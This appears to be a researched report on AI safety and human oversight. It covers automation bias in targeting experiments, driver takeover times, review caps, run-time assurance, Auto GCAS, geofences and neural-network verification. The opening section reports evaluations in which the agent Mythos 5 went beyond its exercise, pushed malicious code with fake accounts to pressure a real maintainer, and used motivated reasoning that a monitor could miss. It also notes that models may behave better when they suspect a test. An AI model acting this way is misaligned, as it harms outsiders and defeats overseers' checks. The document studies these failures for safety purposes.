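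In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, so the figures are weak evidence of how often the public version of a model would do this. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led them to believe the exercise had no legitimate solution, but in others they had everything they needed to solve it and still acted outside the exercise.

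During the attack, Mythos 5 called its targets "personas", as if they were part of the exercise, so it might have stopped if it had known they were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They replayed the task in a simulation, starting just before the attack, and added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its earlier work. These indicated or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.

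Mythos 5 attacked in every replay, even with all 16 additions. But when the investigators stopped and asked it about the same situation, about four additions were enough for it to answer, more than half the time, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope.

The investigators then added a section that explicitly ruled out the attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

The model's reasons for treating people as simulated were often bad. For example, it concluded that a maintainer was an AI because it found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers keep such files too. The investigators call this motivated reasoning, in which a model reaches the conclusion that lets it continue. Such reasoning can also hide misconduct from monitors. After a separate incident of its own involving Mythos 5, Anthropic noted that its monitor would probably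 not have flagged the model's behaviour, because the model's reasoning would have seemed to justify it.

In the July attack, Mythos 5 was dealing with real people but treated them as characters. This weakens the objection that wargames prove nothing because models recognize that they are in a game. The replays were simulations, though, and a model may have detected this, so the investigators left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study.

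### Do newer models behave better?

*Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged the model's conduct, which included overreach and dishonesty, to be severe. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, according to *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026). They disagree on whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because the models suspect they are being tested.

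Six of the seven models in the replays often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said attacking would do harm. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues think part of this improvement may come from the model noticing more often that it might be in a test. If so, a good test result is weaker evidence of how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

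The gap between what models say and what they do also depends on the question asked. When the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models, all from Anthropic.

Newer models are not always safer. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra made such attacks more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

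### Instructions and enforced limits

People often write part of a mandate as an instruction to the model, such as "do not contact anyone outside the exercise". In the AISI replays, an explicit prohibition cut the attack rate from 100% to 12%. With only 25 replays, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%. At 12%, an operator who ran ten such agents independently would have a 72% chance of at least one attacking. The prohibition was in a summary of past work, and it might have worked better in the user's prompt, where such rules normally go.

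Safety instructions may be least effective for the models that most need them. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) gave 72 models 270 harmful instructions for a simulated care robot. The median violation rate was 24% for proprietary models and 73% for open-weight ones. Adding a defence to the prompt made the least safe models only modestly safer, and they remained far too dangerous for a clinic.

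An enforced limit doesn't depend on the model's compliance. In July, the malicious code could not enter the project without a maintainer's approval, and that requirement held. If AISI had allowed connections only to a few approved sites, the agent would probably never have reached the maintainer. AISI has since concluded that containment shouldn't depend on a model following instructions to stay inside its boundaries. Enforcement can also fail, and the agent got around some network restrictions during the attack. But engineers can test a network block without predicting how a model will interpret a written instruction.

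A model's judgement still matters. Limits on websites, force, speed or the number of actions are easy to enforce from outside because they require little understanding of the situation, but avoiding the hazards in Alt's tasks requires more. A limit on the arm's force would not stop it from putting a knife in a toy box, and a ban on moving knives would make it useless in a kitchen.

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes a compromise in which a separate check accepts, rejects or defers each command before it reaches the robot's planner. The check reduced the number of unsafe commands that reached the planner. However, it can reject only the hazards it recognises, so it may miss the danger in a command like "put the knife down over there", which is safe in most kitchens but not all.

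## How well people supervise machines that can kill

Engineers and armies keep people in or on the loop partly because a person can recognise a hazard that an automatic check would miss. But a supervisor helps only if they notice the machine's error in time and are willing to overrule it. Long before machine learning, psychologists were studying how often people do both.

### What automation leaves for people

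Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which deals mainly with chemical plants and similar industrial processes. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the system and take over when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and skill fades without practice. An experienced operator changes a process smoothly with a few small adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. A former expert who has spent months only watching may perform like a novice, and will be taking over when something has already gone wrong. The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, which someone responding to a sudden alarm has no time to do.

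Monitoring a machine is also hard, because even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can monitor the display for them, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

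If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people do, the operator has no good basis for rejecting a particular decision. Bainbridge calls monitoring the computer's decisions "an impossible task", though she allows that a person can judge whether a decision is acceptable overall. For example, an officer can't recheck how software combined thousands of phone records, but can look at a recent photograph and see a playground.

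Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely get to practise. She argues mostly from earlier studies of industry and aviation, and later experiments have tested parts of her argument directly.

### Random advice about whom to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues asked volunteers to play the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, the volunteer saw eight aerial images, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians and shown for 0.65 seconds. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the volunteer had to say which symbol it had carried. After a robot agreed or disagreed, the volunteer answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

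The robot's advice was random, but the volunteers didn't know that. It had told them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. They didn't learn during the task whether an answer was right.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 135, in a laboratory | 423, online |
| First answers that were correct | 72% | 65% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
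| Decisions about firing reversed when the robot disagreed | 62% | 67% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

The robot's appearance made little difference to how persuasive it was. In the first experiment, a life-sized humanoid robot was no more persuasive than a projection of it on a screen. In the second, when the machine disagreed with them, volunteers reversed 68% of their answers if it was a talking humanoid, 69% if it talked but didn't look human, and 65% if it showed its verdict in a text box. The text-box result matters most for targeting, where the advice usually appears on a screen.

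Giving in wasn't necessarily foolish, because an unsure person has good reason to listen to an adviser who may know better. The volunteers were only about 55% confident in their first answers on average, and those who changed their minds had been less confident than those who didn't.

The one clue that the robot was guessing was that it disagreed with the person half the time. A robot that was right in 90% of rounds would have disagreed only about a third of the time with a person who was right in 72% of them. Over 12 rounds, that is a difference between six disagreements and four, which hardly anyone would notice. A supervisor who never learns the outcome of past decisions can't easily tell a good adviser from a useless one.

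Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task doesn't resemble real military procedures, and the volunteers were not soldiers. But they seemed to take the task seriously, since they were more reluctant to change a judgement from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian.

### Identifying aircraft with an AI's help

In a much larger experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested whether knowing about AI changes how people use it. The experiment surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds they did ten real ones, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, after answering, they received advice that was right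 or wrong at random, and they could then change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either well tested or still in testing.

When the adviser was an AI, people with the least background in AI changed their answers about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

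The curve is plausible, but it doesn't directly measure automation bias, because respondents who changed their answers could have been following either good or bad advice. The average respondent got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing, so taking advice was often sensible. The sample also included few real experts, as only 25 respondents answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly.

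Soldiers might be less likely than civilians to switch to a wrong answer after seeing AI advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for officers, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the civilians 9.0%. Among rounds in which the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and AI background.

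The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the survey described the adviser as well tested (8.5% of rounds against 4.6%). The description made little difference to the civilians. A good supervisor should respond as the cadets did, provided that the description is true.

It is less clear why the cadets did better. West Point teaches them about AI, but they were also much better at identifying aircraft, getting 77% of practice rounds right compared with the civilians' 52%. The researchers surveyed the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time far more people had used AI. The statistical adjustment accounts for some of these differences, but it can't show that the AI lessons made the cadets do better.

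Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. That figure is probably too high, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI confirmed a cadet's correct answer, and a cadet who keeps that answer hasn't rejected any advice. The 236 cadets each did five easy rounds, and four of the nine versions of a round had an AI adviser, so about 524 rounds would have had AI advice. The analysis covers 516. Rejecting good advice is still a real danger. The crew of the Vincennes, for example, acted against what their own combat system correctly showed.

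People can also sound more sceptical of a robot's advice than these experiments suggest. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in military settings, participants often doubted that a robot adviser understood morality, and none described following it blindly. But these are people's own accounts of their reasoning, and Holbrook's volunteers might have given similar accounts even though they reversed most of the answers that the robot disputed.

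### Short sessions and long shifts

The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the survey. An officer who reviews targets may work all day for months, so a short session can't measure how fatigue, boredom or habit would affect their judgement. Researchers also can't ethically expose volunteers to the fear and grief of combat.

Half of the advice in these experiments was wrong, whereas a working targeting system might be wrong once in 20 or once in 200 proposals. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. So the experiments may understate how easily a rare error gets past a reviewer who has learned to trust the system.

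Other differences point the opposite way. Real officers have expertise, colleagues and other sources of intelligence, and they know that a mistake could kill someone. But if their superiors give standing orders to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, officers will approve bad targets even when none of them is personally biased.

The aircraft task also tested only errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice. In an error of omission, a person does nothing because the machine gave no warning. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick studied both kinds in a simulated flight task in 1999. People with a very reliable but imperfect aid did worse at monitoring than people with no aid, partly because they missed events that the aid failed to point out.

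For these reasons, neither the 58% from Holbrook's first experiment nor the 8% from West Point is a reliable estimate of how often a real unit would approve wrong targets.

### Taking back the wheel

Researchers have measured supervision most thoroughly in cars that drive themselves but sometimes ask the driver to take over. Takeover time usually runs from the request, or from the event that makes a takeover necessary, to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) gives their mean as 2.72 seconds, with a range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

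The longest of these averages came from a study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Drivers take longer partly because they have time to check their mirrors or adjust their seat. In an emergency they react faster but often brake or steer violently, so a quick takeover is not always safe.

Average takeover times also don't show how long the slowest drivers take, and those drivers are the most likely to crash. In a simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton, 26 drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control when there was no emergency, according to The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*.

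Drivers also need time to steer steadily again after they take the wheel. In the simulator study *Transition to manual*, by Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), this took 35 to 40 seconds at 70 miles per hour, according to Venturer's *Literature Review of Handover Issues*. The table converts these times into distances at 130 kilometres per hour, the highest speed that the main international rule for such cars allows.

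| | Time | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to first steering or braking | 2.7 seconds | 98 metres |
| Ten-second transition demand | 10 seconds | 361 metres |
| Slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's study | 25.7 seconds | 928 metres |
| Steady steering in Merat's study | 35 to 40 seconds | 1.3 to 1.4 kilometres |

That rule is *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads without pedestrians or cyclists. When the system can't continue, it issues a transition demand, a request for the driver to take over, and switches off any built-in screen the driver is using for something else. The system keeps driving while it waits for the driver to respond. If the driver doesn't, the car carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre, normally by stopping. It must wait at least ten seconds after the demand starts before beginning the manoeuvre,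 unless there is a severe failure.

A ten-second warning is enough for most drivers to respond, and slightly longer than studies tend to recommend. Liang and colleagues reviewed such studies and calculated an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds, plus a suggested margin of 6 seconds. A much longer warning might not help, because drivers can mistake a very early request to take over for a false alarm.

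The automatic stop protects against a driver who is asleep, which is considerably better than relying on the driver alone. It gives less protection against a driver who grabs the wheel after eight seconds and steers badly for the next half minute, because under the regulation that is a successful handover. The evidence is also limited because almost all of the studies that Zhang and colleagues analysed used simulators, where drivers are in no danger and probably expect something to happen before the session ends.

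### How many targets a team can check

A driver may have too few seconds to make one decision. Someone who reviews targets can also have too little time, because too many decisions arrive in a day. Kahn and colleagues describe an American army corps that used the Maven system to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war. The corps used 20 people where the earlier cell had needed more than 2,000, which leaves far fewer people to notice a mistake.

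Suppose, for illustration, that a team of 20 reviews the targets a system proposes. The team could spend 20 minutes on each target or 20 seconds, the time Israeli intelligence officers reported for Gaza. Kahn and colleagues consider that report probably wrong.

| Targets reviewed per day | At 20 seconds each | At 20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer working eight hours | 1,440 | 24 |
| Team of 20 | 28,800 | 480 |
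| Team of 20, with two people checking each target | 14,400 | 240 |
| The same, with six hours of reviewing in an eight-hour shift | 10,800 | 180 |

If the army wants two careful checks of every target, the system should send this team no more than 180 proposals a day. In general,

cap = (reviewers × minutes of reviewing per day) / (minutes per check × checks per target)

Without a cap, the time per check has to shrink. If the system proposed 1,000 targets a day and the team had to clear them all, each check would last 3.6 minutes. That figure would follow from the speed of the software, not from a decision by the army that 3.6 minutes was enough.

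A cap leaves some lawful targets unattacked, which can do harm. But if the targets can wait, the army can raise the cap by adding reviewers.

A cap makes careful review possible but doesn't guarantee it, because a tired team could still approve the day's 180 targets in an hour. It also matters who chooses those targets, because software that ranks the proposals can put a wrong one at the top, and the reviewers will never see better ones beyond the first 180. The second reviewer should not see the first one's verdict, or the two checks may fail together, as when several Patriot stations reinforced one another's mistake.

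### Who takes the blame

When supervision fails, the supervisor often takes the blame for a system they only partly controlled. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the nearest human operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. By taking the blame, the operator protects the technology and its makers instead.

Airline pilots are in this position, as Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) explains. Software controls a modern airliner for most of a flight, but American regulations and courts hold the pilots responsible throughout. Memex's *Moral crumple zones* lists other people Elish's idea applies to, including the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the safety driver in Uber's fatal crash.

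The Uber case fits only in part. The driver would have had a few seconds to react if she had been paying attention, so she had some control, and it was reasonable to hold her partly responsible. But the outcome was uneven, because she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, while prosecutors had decided in 2019 not to charge the company despite its poor supervision.

There is a case for holding supervisors responsible. In another experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, published in 2000, people made fewer automation-bias errors if they knew they would have to account for their accuracy or overall performance. But accountability can work only if the supervisor has the time, information and authority to overrule the machine. For example, an officer who has 20 seconds per target can't see a playground that doesn't show in an old photograph, even under threat of punishment.

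Misplaced blame also makes the next accident more likely. If an inquiry blames only the operator, the company or army has little reason to change the design, the staffing or the number of decisions it expects from each person. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act takes a better approach by making a company responsible for how a self-driving car drives.

### What has improved supervision

Some changes help drivers take control faster. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues combined, drivers took control 1.41 seconds sooner when the request to do so came as a sound or vibration than when it appeared only on a display, although few studies tested this. At 130 kilometres per hour, a car covers about 50 metres in 1.4 seconds. Drivers who had already taken over once in the experiment were a second faster the next time. Those holding a phone or other device were 1.33 seconds slower, so keeping their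 hands free should help too. These results don't show that people drove better after taking over.

For decisions based on advice, one promising approach is cognitive forcing, which means designing software to make people think before they accept its answer. The software might delay the advice, show it only on request, or ask people to decide first. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such designs reduced overreliance on an AI that helped people plan healthy meals. But participants liked the most effective designs least, so reviewers under pressure may well look for ways around them.

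Nobody has shown that deciding before seeing the machine's answer works for decisions to kill. Holbrook's volunteers had to answer before the robot did, and they still reversed most of their answers that differed from the robot's. Deciding first probably helps only if people have good enough evidence to be confident in their decision.

To keep operators skilled, Bainbridge suggests that they control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible. She also wants automatic systems to fail obviously, and to make decisions by methods and at a pace that a person can follow, even if this is less efficient. Where a failure would develop within seconds, she thinks the response must be automatic. If engineers can't make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thinks they should not build the plant.

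An army could also measure its reviewers' performance by planting false targets among the real ones. Airport X-ray machines already insert images of weapons into pictures of passengers' bags. Bainbridge warns that operators will stop trusting a computer if someone artificially makes it fail more often, so reviewers should know that some targets are tests, and the software should reveal each test as soon as they have decided. A team shown five planted targets a day would see 100 in 20 working days. If it caught 80, its true detection rate would probably be between about 70% and 90%, at least for errors like the planted ones. If that rate were too low, a commander could reduce the daily cap until it improved.

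## Technical safeguards that override the AI, and how they have performed

Bainbridge thought the response had to be automatic when a failure would develop within seconds. Engineers can give an AI system an automatic response by adding a second, much simpler system that takes control when the AI is about to break a safety limit, which they call run-time assurance. Nobody has to predict what the AI will do, as long as the simpler system can detect that the next action would be dangerous and has a safer one ready.

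NASA's early experience shows why overriding the AI is attractive. In flights between 2006 and 2008, NASA tested a neural network that continually adjusted an aircraft's controls and was supposed to handle faults, among other things. The project encountered unpredictable behaviour in unexpected flight and fault conditions, according to *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026).

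### How run-time assurance works

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe the best-known design, the Simplex architecture. It has a complex controller that nobody has fully verified, a simple backup controller, a monitor and a switch. Many times a second, these parts go through the same steps:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts where the vehicle would be a moment later if it carried out that command.
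3. The monitor checks whether the backup could still keep the vehicle safe from there.
4. If it could, the switch passes the command on. If not, the switch sends the backup's command instead.

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) writes the rule as a formula. If u_des is the command that the complex controller proposes and u_b the backup's command, then the command that reaches the vehicle is

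u_act = u_des if the predicted state is in the safe set, and u_b otherwise.

The safe set contains only states from which the backup can prevent an accident. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but it is outside the safe set because no brakes could stop it in time.

For a more ordinary case, take a car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Its brakes can slow it by 6 m/s², and they take 0.3 seconds to respond. The distance it needs to stop is

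d = v·t + v²/(2a) = 15 × 0.3 + 15²/(2 × 6) = 4.5 + 18.75 ≈ 23 metres.

The monitor must therefore brake before the free distance falls below about 23 metres. If it checks every tenth of a second, the car covers 1.5 metres between checks. If 24 metres are free at one check, the monitor must brake then, because by the next check only 22.5 metres would be left, which is too little to stop in.

This calculation is short enough for an engineer to verify completely, but its result is wrong if its inputs are wrong. On a wet road, where the brakes can slow the car at only 3 m/s², the car needs 42 metres to stop. A monitor still set for a dry road would brake too late, and the car would hit the obstacle at more than 10 metres per second. If the sensor overestimated the distance by 3 metres on a dry road, the car would hit at 6 metres per second. If the sensor missed the obstacle, the monitor would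 not brake at all.

### What the monitor saves in testing

A simple monitor can make a safety claim much easier to test. Suppose, with invented figures, that a driving AI gets into danger once in 100,000 hours and its monitor fails in one of every 1,000 such emergencies. If the two failures are independent, the car crashes once in 100 million hours. Testers could not drive long enough to show that rate directly, but about 3,000 staged emergencies without a monitor failure would show, at 95% confidence, that the monitor fails no more than once in 1,000.

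Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers don't need to verify the monitor again each time the complex controller changes. This partly solves the problem that updates can make a fleet's driving record obsolete, but a new version of the AI may get into kinds of danger that the staged emergencies didn't include. If one faulty camera misleads both the AI and the monitor, their failures are no longer independent, so the crash rate could approach one per 100,000 hours.

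The safe set also must not be too large, or the monitor will act too late. Engineers usually make it too small instead, and *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that safe sets simple enough to check quickly tend to be overcautious. The monitor then interrupts the AI when nothing is wrong, as Uber feared its emergency braking would.

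ASTM International's standard for run-time assurance in unmanned aircraft, F3269, allows for several backups, each for a different danger, such as the ground, other aircraft or a no-fly zone. When two dangers arise at once, the switch has to select which backup to use.

### The F-16 that pulls itself up

In May 2016 a student F-16 pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, shouted over the radio three times for the student to recover. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

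Auto GCAS is the best-documented success of run-time assurance where mistakes can kill. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service in late 2014. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of the company's Israeli branch told a conference in December 2026 that it had saved at least that many. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 F-16s.

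The "complex controller" in these cases was a human pilot. The monitor doesn't depend on how the pilot makes decisions, so the same design can supervise an AI.

Its developers ranked three requirements:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not interfere.
3. Prevent collisions.

Preventing collisions comes last among the system's requirements because the system can take control from a healthy pilot in a working aircraft, and so could cause a crash that would not otherwise have happened. Under the first requirement, it must not act during aerial refuelling or when a part it depends on has failed, and the pilot can interrupt it. Under the second, it must not act during landings, and the pilot can switch it off or choose smaller safety margins for low flying.

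Auto GCAS has one manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5g pull. It continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it started that manoeuvre, and compares the path with a stored map of the terrain plus a safety margin. When the path would enter that margin, the system flies the manoeuvre and gives control back once the aircraft is clear. Engineers can test a single manoeuvre thoroughly and pilots already know it from training, though a more sophisticated system might find a better escape for each situation.

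To decide how late a ground-collision avoidance system should act, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. From the results, the developers decided that an activation doesn't count as a nuisance if it comes less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment the aircraft could still clear the ground. An alert pilot would normally have pulled up by then, so the system rarely has to overrule one.

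This restraint, which MCAS lacked, was essential to the pilots' trust. Hobbs and colleagues report one pilot's view that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off.

### How strong the evidence from the F-16 is

Lockheed helped build Auto GCAS and has a commercial interest in the count of saves. Still, each save leaves flight data, and in a case like the one over Arizona it is hard to believe that the pilot would have recovered in time. Some of the other pilots might have pulled up on their own at the last moment.

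The Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop Auto GCAS, estimates that the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that such crashes cause 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. A count of saves can't confirm the 98% estimate, because it leaves out failures. Even 12 saves in 12 emergencies would show, at 95% confidence, only that the system works more than 78% of the time. The estimate must therefore rest partly on analysis and tests.

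Other aircraft are harder to protect, partly because most cannot pull 5g. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS)* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a report for the FAA, describes tests of a version for small private aircraft. Their autopilots generally pull less than 2g, so the system has to act earlier, which risks more false alarms. It compensated by checking several escape routes. Over 53 flights and 61.3 hours, it rarely interfered with normal flying, and it avoided the ground when the testers recreated real accidents. The tests also revealed critical deficiencies in the software. LeClair and colleagues note that private pilots often ignore or disable existing warning systems that raise too many false alarms.

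### Geofences

A geofence is a boundary on a map that a vehicle's software must not let it cross. Like California's freeway ban, it relies on the vehicle's position and not on what the AI perceives. The software has to act before the vehicle reaches the boundary, because vehicles need room to turn. A fighter flying straight at the boundary at 200 metres per second needs more than 800 metres to turn away, even in a 5g turn.

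*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested a geofence and limits on altitude and g-force on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. The system blends the pilot's command with the backup's, giving the backup more weight as the aircraft approaches a limit. The limits held in all 14 tests, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break them. With no failures in that many tests, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate under similar conditions is below about 19%.

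A person flew the aircraft in those tests. AI has since flown it in harder tasks. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, August 2026) reported that the AI had used infrared sensor data to guide the aircraft into position against another jet. An AI might approach a limit in ways that a test pilot would not try, so the geofence would also need to be tested with the AI in control.

Geofences can also conflict with other safeguards. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and cross a geofence at the same time. If the switch handles the most urgent danger first, the aircraft may pull up and cross the boundary. That is usually the right choice, but it means the geofence can't guarantee that the aircraft stays inside it.

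The more serious weakness is satellite positioning. An enemy can jam it by drowning out the signal, or spoof it by sending a false one. Jamming is easier to deal with, because the monitor can detect that it has lost the signal and start a fallback. Under spoofing, the monitor may calculate that the vehicle is inside the fence when it is kilometres outside. Spoofing also happens well beyond battlefields, and OPSGROUP, an association of flight operations staff, estimated that it affected about 1,500 flights a day by August 2024.

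Inertial navigation provides a partial check. It calculates position from the vehicle's own accelerations and turns, so radio jamming doesn't affect it. But small errors build up, and even a good aircraft system may drift by about two kilometres in an hour. A geofence could allow for this by shrinking as the time since the last reliable position grows. After half an hour it would need an extra margin of about a kilometre, and much more for a cheap drone with poorer sensors. A short time limit therefore makes a limit on area easier to enforce.

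A backup navigation system can fail along with the main one. In December 2023, an F-16 crashed off South Korea in bad weather after both failed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-16 Navigation System Failure in Bad Weather Led to Crash off Korea* (2024). The pilot ejected safely.

Whoever controls a drone's software can also remove the limits on where it can fly. DJI, the largest maker of civilian drones, used to block flights over many American airports and other sensitive sites. In January 2025 it replaced those blocks with warnings that pilots can dismiss.

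### Detectors of unfamiliar input

A geofence can keep a car out of a city where nobody has tested it, but it can't keep strange objects off a familiar street. To detect such objects, engineers can add an out-of-distribution detector, which scores how closely each input resembles the training data and hands control to the backup when the score is too low.

A detector for unfamiliar inputs makes errors much more often than Auto GCAS. Xu and colleagues (2024) tested SCALE, a leading detection method, on a standard set of photographs. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, SCALE also accepted about 17% of images very different from the training data and about 60% of those only somewhat different. The second group probably matters more on a road, where an unfamiliar vehicle still looks fairly similar to a familiar one.

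That threshold would also cause too many false alarms, averaging one every two seconds for a camera that takes ten pictures a second. If one picture in 10,000 showed something unfamiliar and the detector caught 40% of those, only about one alarm in 1,250 would be genuine. Engineers could make the car wait for several alarms in a row before stopping. But successive pictures look alike, so a false alarm may well repeat, and waiting uses up stopping distance.

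Better detectors may not fully solve this. Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that many detectors rely on the wrong kind of evidence. Some measure how uncertain a classifier is, but a classifier may be uncertain about a familiar animal in poor light and confident that a picture of an aeroplane shows a dog. Others use the classifier's features to measure how far an input is from the training data. But training a classifier only to tell cats from dogs doesn't require it to learn features that separate either from an aeroplane.

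These detectors are still useful where a false alarm does little harm. A clinic can have a doctor look at the 5% of retina photographs that a detector wrongly rejects. A munition that wrongly breaks off one attack in 20 loses some military value, but breaking off doesn't kill anyone. The detector's misses remain a problem in both cases, so having one is a poor reason to let an AI do more.

### Proofs about neural networks

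Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program always meets some requirement. Unlike a test, which checks one input at a time, a proof can cover every input in a range.

The standard starting point is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Its developers first stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table using less memory. Each network has five inputs, including the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and 300 neurons. Each neuron passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise.

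Once it is fixed which neurons output zero, the network is a set of linear equations, which a computer can check easily. But 300 neurons allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues (2017) developed a method, Reluplex, that rules out most of these without examining them one by one. They proved, for example, that in a certain range of situations where another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching, nearly all the networks would never report "clear of conflict". For another requirement, Reluplex found an input for which a network gave the wrong advice. Some of the proofs took more than a day.

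Verification has improved much since then. In an annual contest for verification programs, the best ones now solve nearly all the ACAS Xu problems in less than two minutes each. Since 2022 the contest has also included an image network with 138 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Researchers can therefore prove some things about networks thousands of times larger than those in ACAS Xu.

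The difficulty depends on the range of inputs a proof must cover as well as the size of the network. Proofs about large image networks typically cover tiny changes to one picture, such as slightly brighter pixels, but not a second photograph of the same street taken a metre to the left. ACAS Xu is small, but the proofs about it cover wide ranges of distance, direction and speed.

Specifying what an image network should do is also much harder. "Another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching" can be written as a few ranges of numbers. Nobody has a comparable formula for which possible pictures show a pedestrian, so even a faster verification program would lack a precise statement to prove.

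Even a correct proof covers only the property and the mathematical model it specifies. Proving that each piece of advice is sensible doesn't prove that two aircraft will never collide, because that also depends on how the aircraft respond to the advice. Jia and Rinard (2021) showed that rounding errors can make a neural network running on a real computer violate a property that a verification program had proved about its mathematical model.

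*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) proposes another way to certify neural networks. In an earlier version of the idea (Damour and colleagues, 2021), an aircraft uses the small networks where analysis has shown that they match the original ACAS Xu table, and a stored part of the table everywhere else. This saves less memory than using the networks alone, but nobody has to prove that the networks are right everywhere.

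### Measuring danger

Auto GCAS works as well as it does partly because the danger it guards against is easy to define. The aircraft must stay above the ground, which hardly changes, and the system can calculate the distance between them from the aircraft's position and a map.
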